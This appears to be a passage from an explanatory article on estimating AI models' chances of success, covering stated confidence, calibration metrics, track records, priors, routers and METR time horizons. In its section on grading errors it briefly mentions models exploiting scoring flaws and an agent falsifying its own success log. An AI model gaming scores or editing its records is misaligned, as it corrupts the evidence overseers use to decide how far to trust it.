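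Asking a different company's model offers little protection either. Before the work, all three models agreed on whether the task would succeed (an estimate above or below 50%) for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the fault-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

The inflated estimates don't seem to come from models favoring their own work. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches did succeed more often over the full set of tasks, so their higher ratings may have been partly justified.

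### A constant 35% does better

The simplest track record for GPT-5.2-Codex is its overall success rate, 35%. Suppose one forecaster gives every patch 73%, the average from the neutral reviews, and another gives every patch 35%. Their Brier scores are:

0.35 × (1 − 0.73)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.73)² = 0.026 + 0.346 ≈ 0.37

0.35 × (1 − 0.35)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.35)² = 0.148 + 0.080 ≈ 0.23

The real reviewer scored 0.40, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 73%. Its estimates varied from patch to patch, but the variation was so weakly related to the results that it added more error than it removed. The next table compares the other estimates with the constant forecast.

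| Forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex, Brier score | Gemini 3 Pro, Brier score | Claude Opus 4.5, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Neutral review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Fault-finding review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| The model's success rate for every task | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The constant forecast has the best score in every column. The comparison favors it somewhat, because it uses the success rate on the same 100 tasks, and a programmer would have only the rate on earlier ones. But an error in the constant makes little difference. If the log had shown 45% instead of 35%, the Brier score would have risen by 0.01. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the rate in the log would have to be off by about 29 points before the constant forecast scored as poorly as the fault-finding review.

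The reviewers could also use the log to correct their estimates. *Platt scaling*, a common form of recalibration, fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and outcomes:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × estimate + b))

The fitting procedure chooses a and b so that the corrected probabilities match the outcomes as closely as possible. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the neutral reviews of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. ECE would probably be higher on new tasks, because even a constant forecast at exactly the right rate would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance in a new batch of 100.

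Platt scaling leaves the order of the estimates unchanged as long as a is positive, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. If the programmer has time to check the 20 least promising patches by hand, she will pick the same 20 whether she uses the corrected estimates or the original ones. With discrimination this weak, the corrected estimates also have to stay near 35%, so they are not much better than the constant forecast.

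Improving the ranking requires different information and can make calibration worse. For GPT-5.2-Codex, taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work gave the best AUROC of any method in the study, 0.68, but also the worst ECE, 0.44. If the AUROC stays that high on more tasks, this combination would be the better starting point for recalibration despite its ECE.

### Newer models

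Some recent models do much better than this on questions with short answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models by the accuracy of their stated confidence. The last column of the table shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
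|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three models clearly beat the constant, so their confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The other three did no better than the constant, or did worse. A human tester had the lowest ECE in the comparison. The two older Claude and Gemini models have much higher ECE than their successors, which suggests progress, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, has the worst figures of all.

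Models also differed widely in other 2026 tests. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked ten models for an answer, a short justification and a probability of being correct on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but several models were strongly overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 overestimated its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the most overconfident model overestimated its accuracy by 59.6 points.

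*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as question-answering agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the top of the confidence scale for almost every answer. In the condition with buried evidence, it rated 118 of 123 answers at 90 or above. Its average confidence in those answers was 98%, but only 81% of them were right. Only one of the other five was right, so its lower ratings were informative but too rare to identify most of the errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

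### The same model on different tasks

A model can look well calibrated on one set of questions and very poorly calibrated on another. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA), competition mathematics (AIME) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). These are the results for three of the models.

| Model | MedQA: accuracy, ECE | AIME: accuracy, ECE | SimpleQA: accuracy, ECE |
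|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92%, 0.03 | 67%, 0.18 | 30%, 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 91%, 0.04 | 12%, 0.74 | 21%, 0.71 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 87%, 0.04 | 85%, 0.06 | 20%, 0.61 |

ECE is low where accuracy is high. GPT-4o was probably overconfident at every confidence level on the two harder sets, AIME and SimpleQA. If so, its average confidence was about 86% on AIME and 92% on SimpleQA. The model apparently stated roughly the same confidence on every set, which happened to be about right on MedQA, where its accuracy was 91%.

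How well stated confidence ranked answers also varied by task. Wu and colleagues order a model's answers from most to least confident, calculate the error rate up to and including each answer, and report the average of these rates. A random ranking would give an average close to the model's overall error rate. GPT-4o's average was 5% on MedQA, where 9% of all its answers were wrong, so the ranking was useful there. On SimpleQA, its average was 76%, against an overall error rate of 79%.

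The study's main measure, the *behavioral alignment score* (BAS), estimates what a user would gain by relying on the stated confidence. The user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least some threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t / (1 − t), and declining to use an answer earns 0. A cautious user has a high threshold, so a mistake is very costly. For an answer with confidence s, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

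s if the answer is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer gets a BAS of −1.40 at 90% confidence and −3.62 at 99%. BAS can therefore distinguish models with similar ECE. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE on SimpleQA, 0.68 and 0.69, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so by this measure a user would have done better to ignore their answers.

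Two simple changes improved the scores. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most likely one, raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25, while accuracy and ranking hardly changed for the models in this comparison. Recalibrating on questions with known answers reduced Llama's ECE from 0.68 to 0.015 and raised its BAS to 0.024. But Llama answered 19% of these questions correctly, and always forecasting 19% would have given a BAS of about 0.02. As with Platt scaling on the coding tasks, the corrected probabilities were well calibrated but little more useful than the base rate.

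Tools can also raise or lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with versions that could search for information or run code. They looked only at questions the model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in the wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% when a prompt let the model search, and 95% after training to use search. On one set of competition mathematics problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% without tools to 92% with code and 87% after training to use code.

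The researchers think this contrast arises because search returns noisy text that can make a wrong answer look well supported, while a program's output can expose a mistake. But the search and code tests used different kinds of questions, so the tool may not be the only reason. Confidence of 87% is still far too high for answers that are all wrong.

### When stated confidence ranks tasks usefully

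Stated confidence can't rank tasks unless it varies between them, and essay marking is an extreme case of too little variation. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark psychology assignments from British universities and rate their confidence in each mark from 0 to 100. Each model marked a subset of 153 assignments under 27 different prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a confidence of 62 in 56% of these replies, Gemini 3 Flash gave 85 in 47%, and GPT-5.4 gave 78 in 39%.

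Claude's confidence did not correlate with the size of its marking errors. For the other two models, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. The researchers discarded the confidence ratings and relied on each model's accuracy on assignments with known marks when combining the models' marks.

When a model's confidence varies, it can help rank answers by how likely they are to be right, even if the ratings are far too high. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to interpret 161 images from laboratory work, such as gels and plasmid maps, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Seven of the models gave ratings below 4 often enough for a comparison. Their answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest, but at most 30% of those answers were right. The other two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, rated more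 than 96% of their answers 4 or 5.

Verbalized confidence can also be useful for ranking very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, higher than any in Kaddour's study. That is a good result because the model had already excluded problems it thought it was unlikely to solve, and similar tasks are usually harder to rank than a mixture of easy and hard ones.

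People can use a model's stated confidence to sort its answers roughly without trusting the confidence level itself. Choi and colleagues simulated an audit in which people check 200 of GPT-5.5's answers to estimate its accuracy on MMLU-Pro. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. The estimate had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of 200, so grouping lets people check roughly a fifth fewer answers for the same error. The estimate is valid even if the confidence is inflated, because people check a random sample from every group.

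Ranking tends to fail when a wrong answer looks just as convincing to the model as a right one. A plausible patch or a misleading writing style can have this effect. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest author had written in the most formal style, and the oldest had written casually about ice hockey. The table covers every version of the task that required a single confidence rating. A positive correlation means that confidence was higher when the model was right.

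| Model | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | −0.27 |

For the last three models, more confident answers were more often wrong, so sending the least confident ones to a person for checking would have been counterproductive. The study has only three texts, which Lee used because their style was misleading about their age. It shows that ranking answers by confidence can fail badly on misleading material, but not how common such material is.

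The average confidence in the table varies far more between models than between any one model's right and wrong answers, so comparing the stated confidence of different models is risky, even when each model ranks its own tasks reasonably well. In the version of the task without background information, DeepSeek V4 had an average confidence of 88% and matched 23% of the texts correctly, while Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of 67% and matched 94% correctly.

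## How past results become a probability of success

Turning past results into a probability of success requires deciding what counts as a success, which past tasks resemble the new one, and how far to trust a small number of results. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing which tasks to count is harder, and adding more results doesn't correct an estimate based on the wrong tasks.

### Counting successes

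The programmer has to judge every job by the same definition of success. A bug might count as fixed if the model's first patch passes all the project's tests within an hour. Allowing three attempts would raise the success rate even though the model hadn't changed. Jobs that crash or run out of time should count as failures if the programmer has to redo them, because leaving them out inflates the rate.

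Suppose one model has fixed 7 of 8 bugs and another has fixed 70 of 80. Both have succeeded 87.5% of the time, but eight results are much weaker evidence than eighty. Statisticians usually handle this with a *prior*, a description of how plausible each success rate seems before any results come in. The Beta(1,1) prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the estimated chance of success on the next task is

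(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the log.

| Record | Plain share | Estimate with a Beta(1,1) prior | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 8 / 10 = 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.97 |
| 70 of 80 | 0.875 | 71 / 82 = 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.93 |

The programmer needs only the estimate to judge a model's chance of success on the next bug. The interval shows how much that estimate could still change with more results, which helps the programmer decide whether to keep testing a model. Here the first model's interval contains all of the second's, so the log gives little reason to prefer the second model.

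The formula assumes that the results are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Eighty attempts spread over ten such tasks therefore predict success on a new task much less reliably than one attempt at each of eighty tasks.

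### A better starting point than one half

The Beta(1,1) prior pulls every estimate toward 50%, which is a poor guess for a model that usually succeeds. A more general formula is

(s + k × m) / (n + k)

Here m is the starting rate and k is the number of imaginary results it counts as. Beta(1,1) corresponds to m = 0.5 and k = 2. A natural choice for m is the model's overall success rate. Statisticians call the pull toward m *shrinkage*.

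Suppose a model fixes 90% of bugs overall but has tried only four in a new category. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of four estimates of its success rate in that category, first if the true rate is 85% and then if it is 50%.

| Estimate after s successes in four tasks | Typical error if the true rate is 85% | Typical error if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share, s / 4 | 18 points | 25 points |
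| Toward one half, (s + 1) / 6 | 17 points | 17 points |
| Toward 90% with k = 2, (s + 1.8) / 6 | 12 points | 21 points |
| Toward 90% with k = 10, (s + 9) / 14 | 6 points | 29 points |

In a category where the model's success rate is close to its overall rate, shrinking the estimate toward the overall rate cuts the error by up to two thirds. In a category where the model is unusually weak, shrinking with k = 10 makes the estimate worse than the plain share, though k = 2 still improves it slightly. The best k therefore depends on how much the model's rate varies between categories. If the overall rate is m and the category rates have a standard deviation of d, a reasonable k is m(1 − m) / d² − 1. For an overall rate of 90% and a standard deviation of nine points, k is about 10. With that much variation, a category at 50% would be very rare. The choice of prior matters less as results accumulate.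 With 70 successes in 80 tasks, the estimate is 0.87 with the Beta(1,1) prior and 0.88 with the strongest prior in the table.

### Giving recent results more weight

A plain count gives last year's results the same weight as yesterday's, which is a problem if the model or its tools have changed. A *moving average* updates the estimate p after each task:

new p = p + a(r − p)

The result r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the parameter a sets how fast the estimate changes. With a = 0.1 and an estimate of 60%, a success raises the estimate to 64% and a failure lowers it to 54%. Each update multiplies the weight of every earlier result by 0.9. A result has a weight of 10% when it is new, 3.5% ten tasks later and 0.05% fifty tasks later.

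Suppose an update raises the cheap model's true success rate from 60% to 80%. After ten more tasks, the moving average will on average have risen to 73%, which is 65% of the way to the new rate. A plain average of 100 old results and ten new ones would be about 62%.

The moving average is noisier, however, because it relies on fewer results. Its *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted results that would give an estimate with the same variance. After many tasks at a constant success rate p, the variance of the moving average is p(1 − p) × a / (2 − a), so the effective sample size is (2 − a) / a, or 19 when a = 0.1. A common rule of thumb, 1 / a, gives 10, which understates how much data the estimate uses. 1 / a is the average age of the results, counting the newest as one task old.

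With only nineteen results and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is nine points, so a fall from 80% to 70% may be chance. Setting a to 0.02 raises the effective sample size to 99, but the average then needs about 34 tasks to close half the gap after the true rate changes. The average also weights each result by how many tasks have followed it, regardless of how much time has passed. In a category with one job a month, a = 0.1 therefore gives an estimate based on results that are typically most of a year old.

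### Which past tasks count as similar

Philosophers of probability call the choice of category the reference class problem. Narrowing a category can reveal large differences in success rates, but it may leave too few results to estimate each rate well. The programmer's log of 100 bugs gives an overall rate of 60% with a standard error of five points. Splitting it evenly into small and large bugs raises the standard error to six or seven points, but the split is worthwhile because it shows that the rates are 80% and 40%. Splitting each half again into ten programming languages would leave five bugs per group and a standard error of about 20 points. Shrinkage helps here too, if each small group's estimate starts from the rate of the larger group that contains it.

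Subjects are the easiest categories to use because many tasks already have subject labels. Accuracy can differ greatly between subjects. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested three small models whose overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 31% to 44%, but accuracy was only 16% in law and 29% in engineering. The best model can also change with the subject. *CARGO* (Barrak, Fourati and colleagues, 2025) had language models judge the replies of four models to prompts in five categories. DeepSeek V3 ranked first on the most prompts overall (2,164, compared with 2,025 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but Claude was clearly ahead in coding, so a programmer who relied on the overall ranking would have picked the wrong model.

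When prompts have no subject labels, a program can group them by their text. An encoder turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar lists. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) does this with Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human comparisons between two models' replies to the same prompt. Gu sorts the prompts into 30 clusters and calculates the share of comparisons that each model won in each cluster.

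Gu's proposed system assigns each new request to a cluster, which the user can see and correct. It then picks the model with the highest win rate in that cluster. If more than a set share of the cluster's comparisons ended in ties, the system treats the task as risky and adds safeguards, such as asking a clarifying question or having the second-best model check the work. In a test on the same data, removing the clusters made a statistical model worse at predicting which reply people had preferred.

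A model's win rate doesn't measure how often it succeeds, because people sometimes prefer a wrong answer and the rate depends on the model's opponents. A tie may also mean that both replies were good, in which case extra checks waste money. If the programmer knew that a model wins 45% of comparisons about programming, they still wouldn't know how many of its patches work.

### Error rates by cluster and nearest neighbors

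UniRoute, the cluster-based router, uses a small set of prompts with known answers instead of preferences. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, write its rule as choosing the model with the lowest value of

error rate in the prompt's cluster + λ × cost

where λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save money. To add a newly released model, the operator only has to run it on the same prompts, without retraining the router. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with more than 30 models that the router had not seen during training.

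The next table applies the rule to the bug example. It assumes that the strong model fails on 5% of small bugs and 30% of large ones, and that λ × cost is 0.04 for the cheap model and 0.20 for the strong one.

| Cluster | Cheap model | Strong model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bugs | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | Cheap |
| Large bugs | 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | Strong |
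| Both sizes in one cluster, half each | 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.44 | 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.375 | Strong |

With a single cluster, the router has only each model's overall error rate, so it sends every bug to the same model. The second cluster lets it save money on small bugs.

Clustering can put two similar prompts in different clusters. A *nearest-neighbor* method avoids this by using the model's success rate on the k past prompts whose embeddings are most similar to the new prompt's. The estimate is noisy when k is small, but a large k brings in prompts that have little in common with the new one.

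Choosing a model by a prompt's nearest neighbors works well when new prompts resemble old ones, but mostly because the neighbors fall into categories that people could have labeled by hand. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, examined two router benchmarks, RouterBench and SPROUT, each of which combines several older question sets. Of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbors, 95.5% came from the same question set on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT. Looking up which model did best on the prompt's own set was competitive with far more elaborate routers. Choosing by neighbors did only slightly better on average than looking up the best model for the prompt's set and topic.

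### Success curves by task length

Difficulty would make a good category, but it's hard to know before the attempt. Torti and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by the share of models that solve it, which requires running those models first. METR instead uses the time a skilled person takes to do the task. It fits a curve to each model's results, which in a simplified form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

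where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task.

Fitting one curve to results from all task lengths means that no single length needs many results. However, failures on very short tasks can then change the estimate for very long ones. In an analysis from March 2026, METR (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without those failures.

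The same analysis includes an example of shrinkage. METR compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Giving all models the same β predicted these results better than estimating a separate β for each model, because with only about 230 tasks, the separate estimates added more noise than information.

These curves are a form of *item response theory*, which test designers developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In its simplest form,

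log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If older models have attempted a task, their results can be used to estimate its difficulty. A new model's probability of success can then be calculated from that difficulty and the model's results on other tasks. If no model has attempted the task, its difficulty has to be estimated from something else, such as how long the task takes a person.

The time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose steadily elsewhere. With β = 1, METR's formula would give a model with a three-minute horizon a 9% chance on a 30-minute task, while the new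 curve would put it much closer to 50%. The new curves also predicted held-out results better. The fullest version of their model adds a separate difficulty for each task and each group of related tasks, since two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

A task's length is also uncertain. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and METR found that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If a job estimated at one hour takes four, the chance of success in the example above falls from 80% to 50%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but someone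 predicting success on a particular job needs the horizon itself.

Many of the tasks are also now too easy for strong models. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. For example, METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Task length alone does not capture this difference, so a useful category also has to reflect how clearly a program can check the result.

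### When new tasks differ from old ones

A track record can be a very poor guide to kinds of tasks it doesn't contain. Torti and colleagues removed one set of questions at a time from the router's past data and then routed the prompts in that set. A nearest-neighbor router always finds neighbors, but most of them came from a single other set that was similar in topic or format, and that set was rarely the best predictor of which model to use. The next table shows the average score, which is accuracy minus a penalty for cost.

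| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest neighbors, text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Weighted average over past sets, text embeddings | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| 100 nearest neighbors, activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted average over past sets, activations | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

With ordinary text embeddings, the neighbors were no more useful than each model's overall record. Averaging over several past sets did better because no single misleading set could dominate the estimate. The last two rows replace the text embedding with Qwen2.5-7B's activations on the prompt. This improved the choice of neighbors even though Qwen was not answering the questions. Neighbors found this way more often had the same answer format as the new prompt, which explains part of the gain.

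Nguyen found a similar failure in May 2026 with a simple correctness model, a classifier trained on past outcomes to predict success from a question's text embedding. The training data were about 1,000 results per model from three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answering MMLU-Pro questions. Nguyen then tested the classifier on other MMLU-Pro questions and on TriviaQA. The AUROCs below are averaged over the three models.

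| Signal | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on past MMLU-Pro results | 0.662 | 0.546 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it can answer | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Average token log-probability of the answer | 0.681 | 0.782 |

The classifier did little better than chance on TriviaQA, with AUROCs from 0.512 to 0.564 for the individual models. It had learned which regions of the embedding space held easy MMLU-Pro questions, and TriviaQA questions fall in other regions.

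The best signal on the new questions was average token log-probability, the mean logarithm of the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its own answer. Nguyen never asked the models to state a probability, so the result doesn't show that verbalized confidence also still works when the task changes. The method in the second row comes closest to asking, but it also uses an internal probability, the one for the word "yes".

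Token log-probability is available only after the model has answered, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds, while the classifier took less than a millisecond. Both signals from the models scored higher on TriviaQA than on MMLU-Pro, so right answers may simply be easier to tell from wrong ones on TriviaQA. The study covers only small models and factual questions, and it doesn't test whether collecting some TriviaQA results would improve the classifier. On MMLU-Pro, the classifier's performance was erratic with 25 or 50 examples and began to settle after about 250, so a program facing a new kind of task would probably need a few hundred graded attempts before such a predictor became useful.

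### Changes to the model, its tools or the grading

A developer can replace a model without changing its name, and new tools can change a model's success rate. When METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026 with more tasks and different testing software, all the estimates shifted somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). The log should therefore record the model version, tools and time limit for each result.

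After an upgrade, the old record is still a reasonable starting point. The programmer could count the cheap model's 60 successes in 100 tasks as only six successes in ten. If the new version then fixes seven of its first eight bugs, the estimate is (7 + 6) / 18 = 72%. Counting all 108 results equally would give 62%, and ignoring the old version's record and using the Beta(1,1) prior would give 80%.

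Benchmark results can also mislead because a model may have seen the questions or answers during training. One check is to compare results on public and private tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than about 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, leaving them out lowered the horizon from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is good at the kind of optimization problem that several of them involve. Under either explanation, the 12-hour figure overstates the model's chance of fixing a programmer's bugs if they are nothing like those problems.

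Even an accurate benchmark record may not predict success on ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or an unfamiliar company's code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's record of actual use, agents finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is 33 times longer in projections from benchmarks than in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than in Google's. These projections convert scores on another index into METR horizons, and the companies' tasks are different, so the exact ratios mean little. But the gaps are so large that a short log of one's own jobs may be a better guide than a long benchmark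 record.

Grading errors are harder to notice because more data doesn't remove them. Suppose the cheap model really fixes 60% of bugs, and the tests wrongly pass one in ten of its bad patches. As the log grows, its success rate will approach 64%, and the interval will narrow around that wrong number. The error is larger for weak models because they produce more bad patches that the tests can wrongly pass. METR uses software and people to look for runs in which a model exploited a scoring flaw, and rescores them. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. An agent that can edit the log could also falsify it.

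### Results that nobody sees

Most systems record an outcome only for the model that received the task, and this can make the worse model look better. Suppose a strong model fixes 95% of small bugs and 70% of large ones, while a cheap model fixes 80% and 40%. A programmer who suspects this sends the cheap model 90 small bugs and 10 large ones, and the strong model 10 small bugs and 90 large ones. On average, the recorded success rate would be 76% for the cheap model and 72.5% for the strong one, even though the strong model is better at both kinds of bug.

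| Model | Small bugs fixed | Large bugs fixed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 76% |
| Strong | 9.5 of 10 on average | 63 of 90 | 72.5% |

The cheap model has the better overall record although it does worse on both sizes of task. Comparing the models separately for each size corrects the problem in this case, but a programmer may also assign tasks by a hunch that the log doesn't record. Sending a few tasks to a randomly chosen model gives a comparison free of this bias.

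Missing results can also leave errors in a record uncorrected. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a model's answer or sends it to a human expert. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. It keeps a separate record for each level of confidence, which can be measured, for example, by agreement among several sampled answers.

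Suppose answers at one level are right 60% of the time, and the system accepts them once its estimate exceeds 80%. The first three reviewed answers will all be right about one time in five (0.6³ = 0.22). A plain average would then be 100%, so the system would stop sending such answers to experts and no later result could lower the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a lower confidence bound, which stays low until there is enough evidence. For a run of 50,000 queries, the length of some of their experiments, their formula gives a bound of about 1% after three right answers in three reviews. With the cutoff fixed at 80%, the system would need 60 right answers in a row before it stopped sending them for review. This caution takes more expert time, so their method also takes into account how many answers are already waiting for review.

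## Predicting one answer, one question or a category of tasks

"The cheap model's chance of success" can refer to a finished patch, to a bug that the model could attempt many times, or to a category of bugs. Suppose the model fixes 40% of large bugs, would fix one particular large bug in 70% of attempts, and has just written a patch for that bug that doesn't work. The right probability is 40% for the category, 70% for the bug and 0% for the patch, so a forecast of 70% would be correct only for the bug.

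| Target | What to ask the model | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | "Is this patch correct?" | Whether this patch passes the tests |
| One question | "Before you start, how likely are you to fix this bug?" | The share of many attempts at this bug that succeed |
| A category | "What share of large bugs can you fix?" | The share of past large bugs that the model fixed |

Most logs contain one attempt per task, so they give a success rate for a category but not for a single task. UniRoute's error rates and METR's curves also describe categories, which UniRoute forms by similarity and METR by task length. A nearest-neighbor method or a correctness model estimates success on each new question separately, using results on other questions. Of the signals from the model itself, token probability and P(True) apply to one answer, while P(IK) applies to one question. Agreement among samples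 also applies to one question, but it measures how often the model repeats an answer, which may be wrong.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to describe their own behavior consistently. It distinguishes a comparison of two questions ("I am more confident on x1 than x2") from a claim about a category ("My accuracy on math questions is ~70%"). Its table uses the math claim as the example of calibration, but its scoring rule compares a stated confidence with accuracy over repeated answers to the same question. A model that stated 70% for every math question could be exactly right about its overall math accuracy and still score poorly under that rule.

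### Scoring confidence against one try or many

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, give names to the two targets that concern a single question. *Response calibration* compares confidence with the correctness of one sampled answer. *Capability calibration* compares it with the model's *expected accuracy* on the question, which is the probability that a randomly sampled answer is correct:

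μ = P(a sampled answer to this question is correct)

Because μ, the model's true success rate on a question, can't be observed directly, Yang and colleagues estimated it by sampling 100 answers to each question and calculating the share that were correct. For a question with a true rate of 70%, this estimate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

A model's success rate on a question is fairly stable. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) randomly split 50 answers per question from the open model Qwen3-8B into halves. On each of six benchmarks, the per-question success rates in the two halves had a rank correlation of at least 0.85.

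Both kinds of calibration can use the Brier score. If s is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the response loss is the average of (s − c)² and the capability loss is the average of (s − μ)². Yang and colleagues prove that

capability loss = expected response loss − average of μ(1 − μ)

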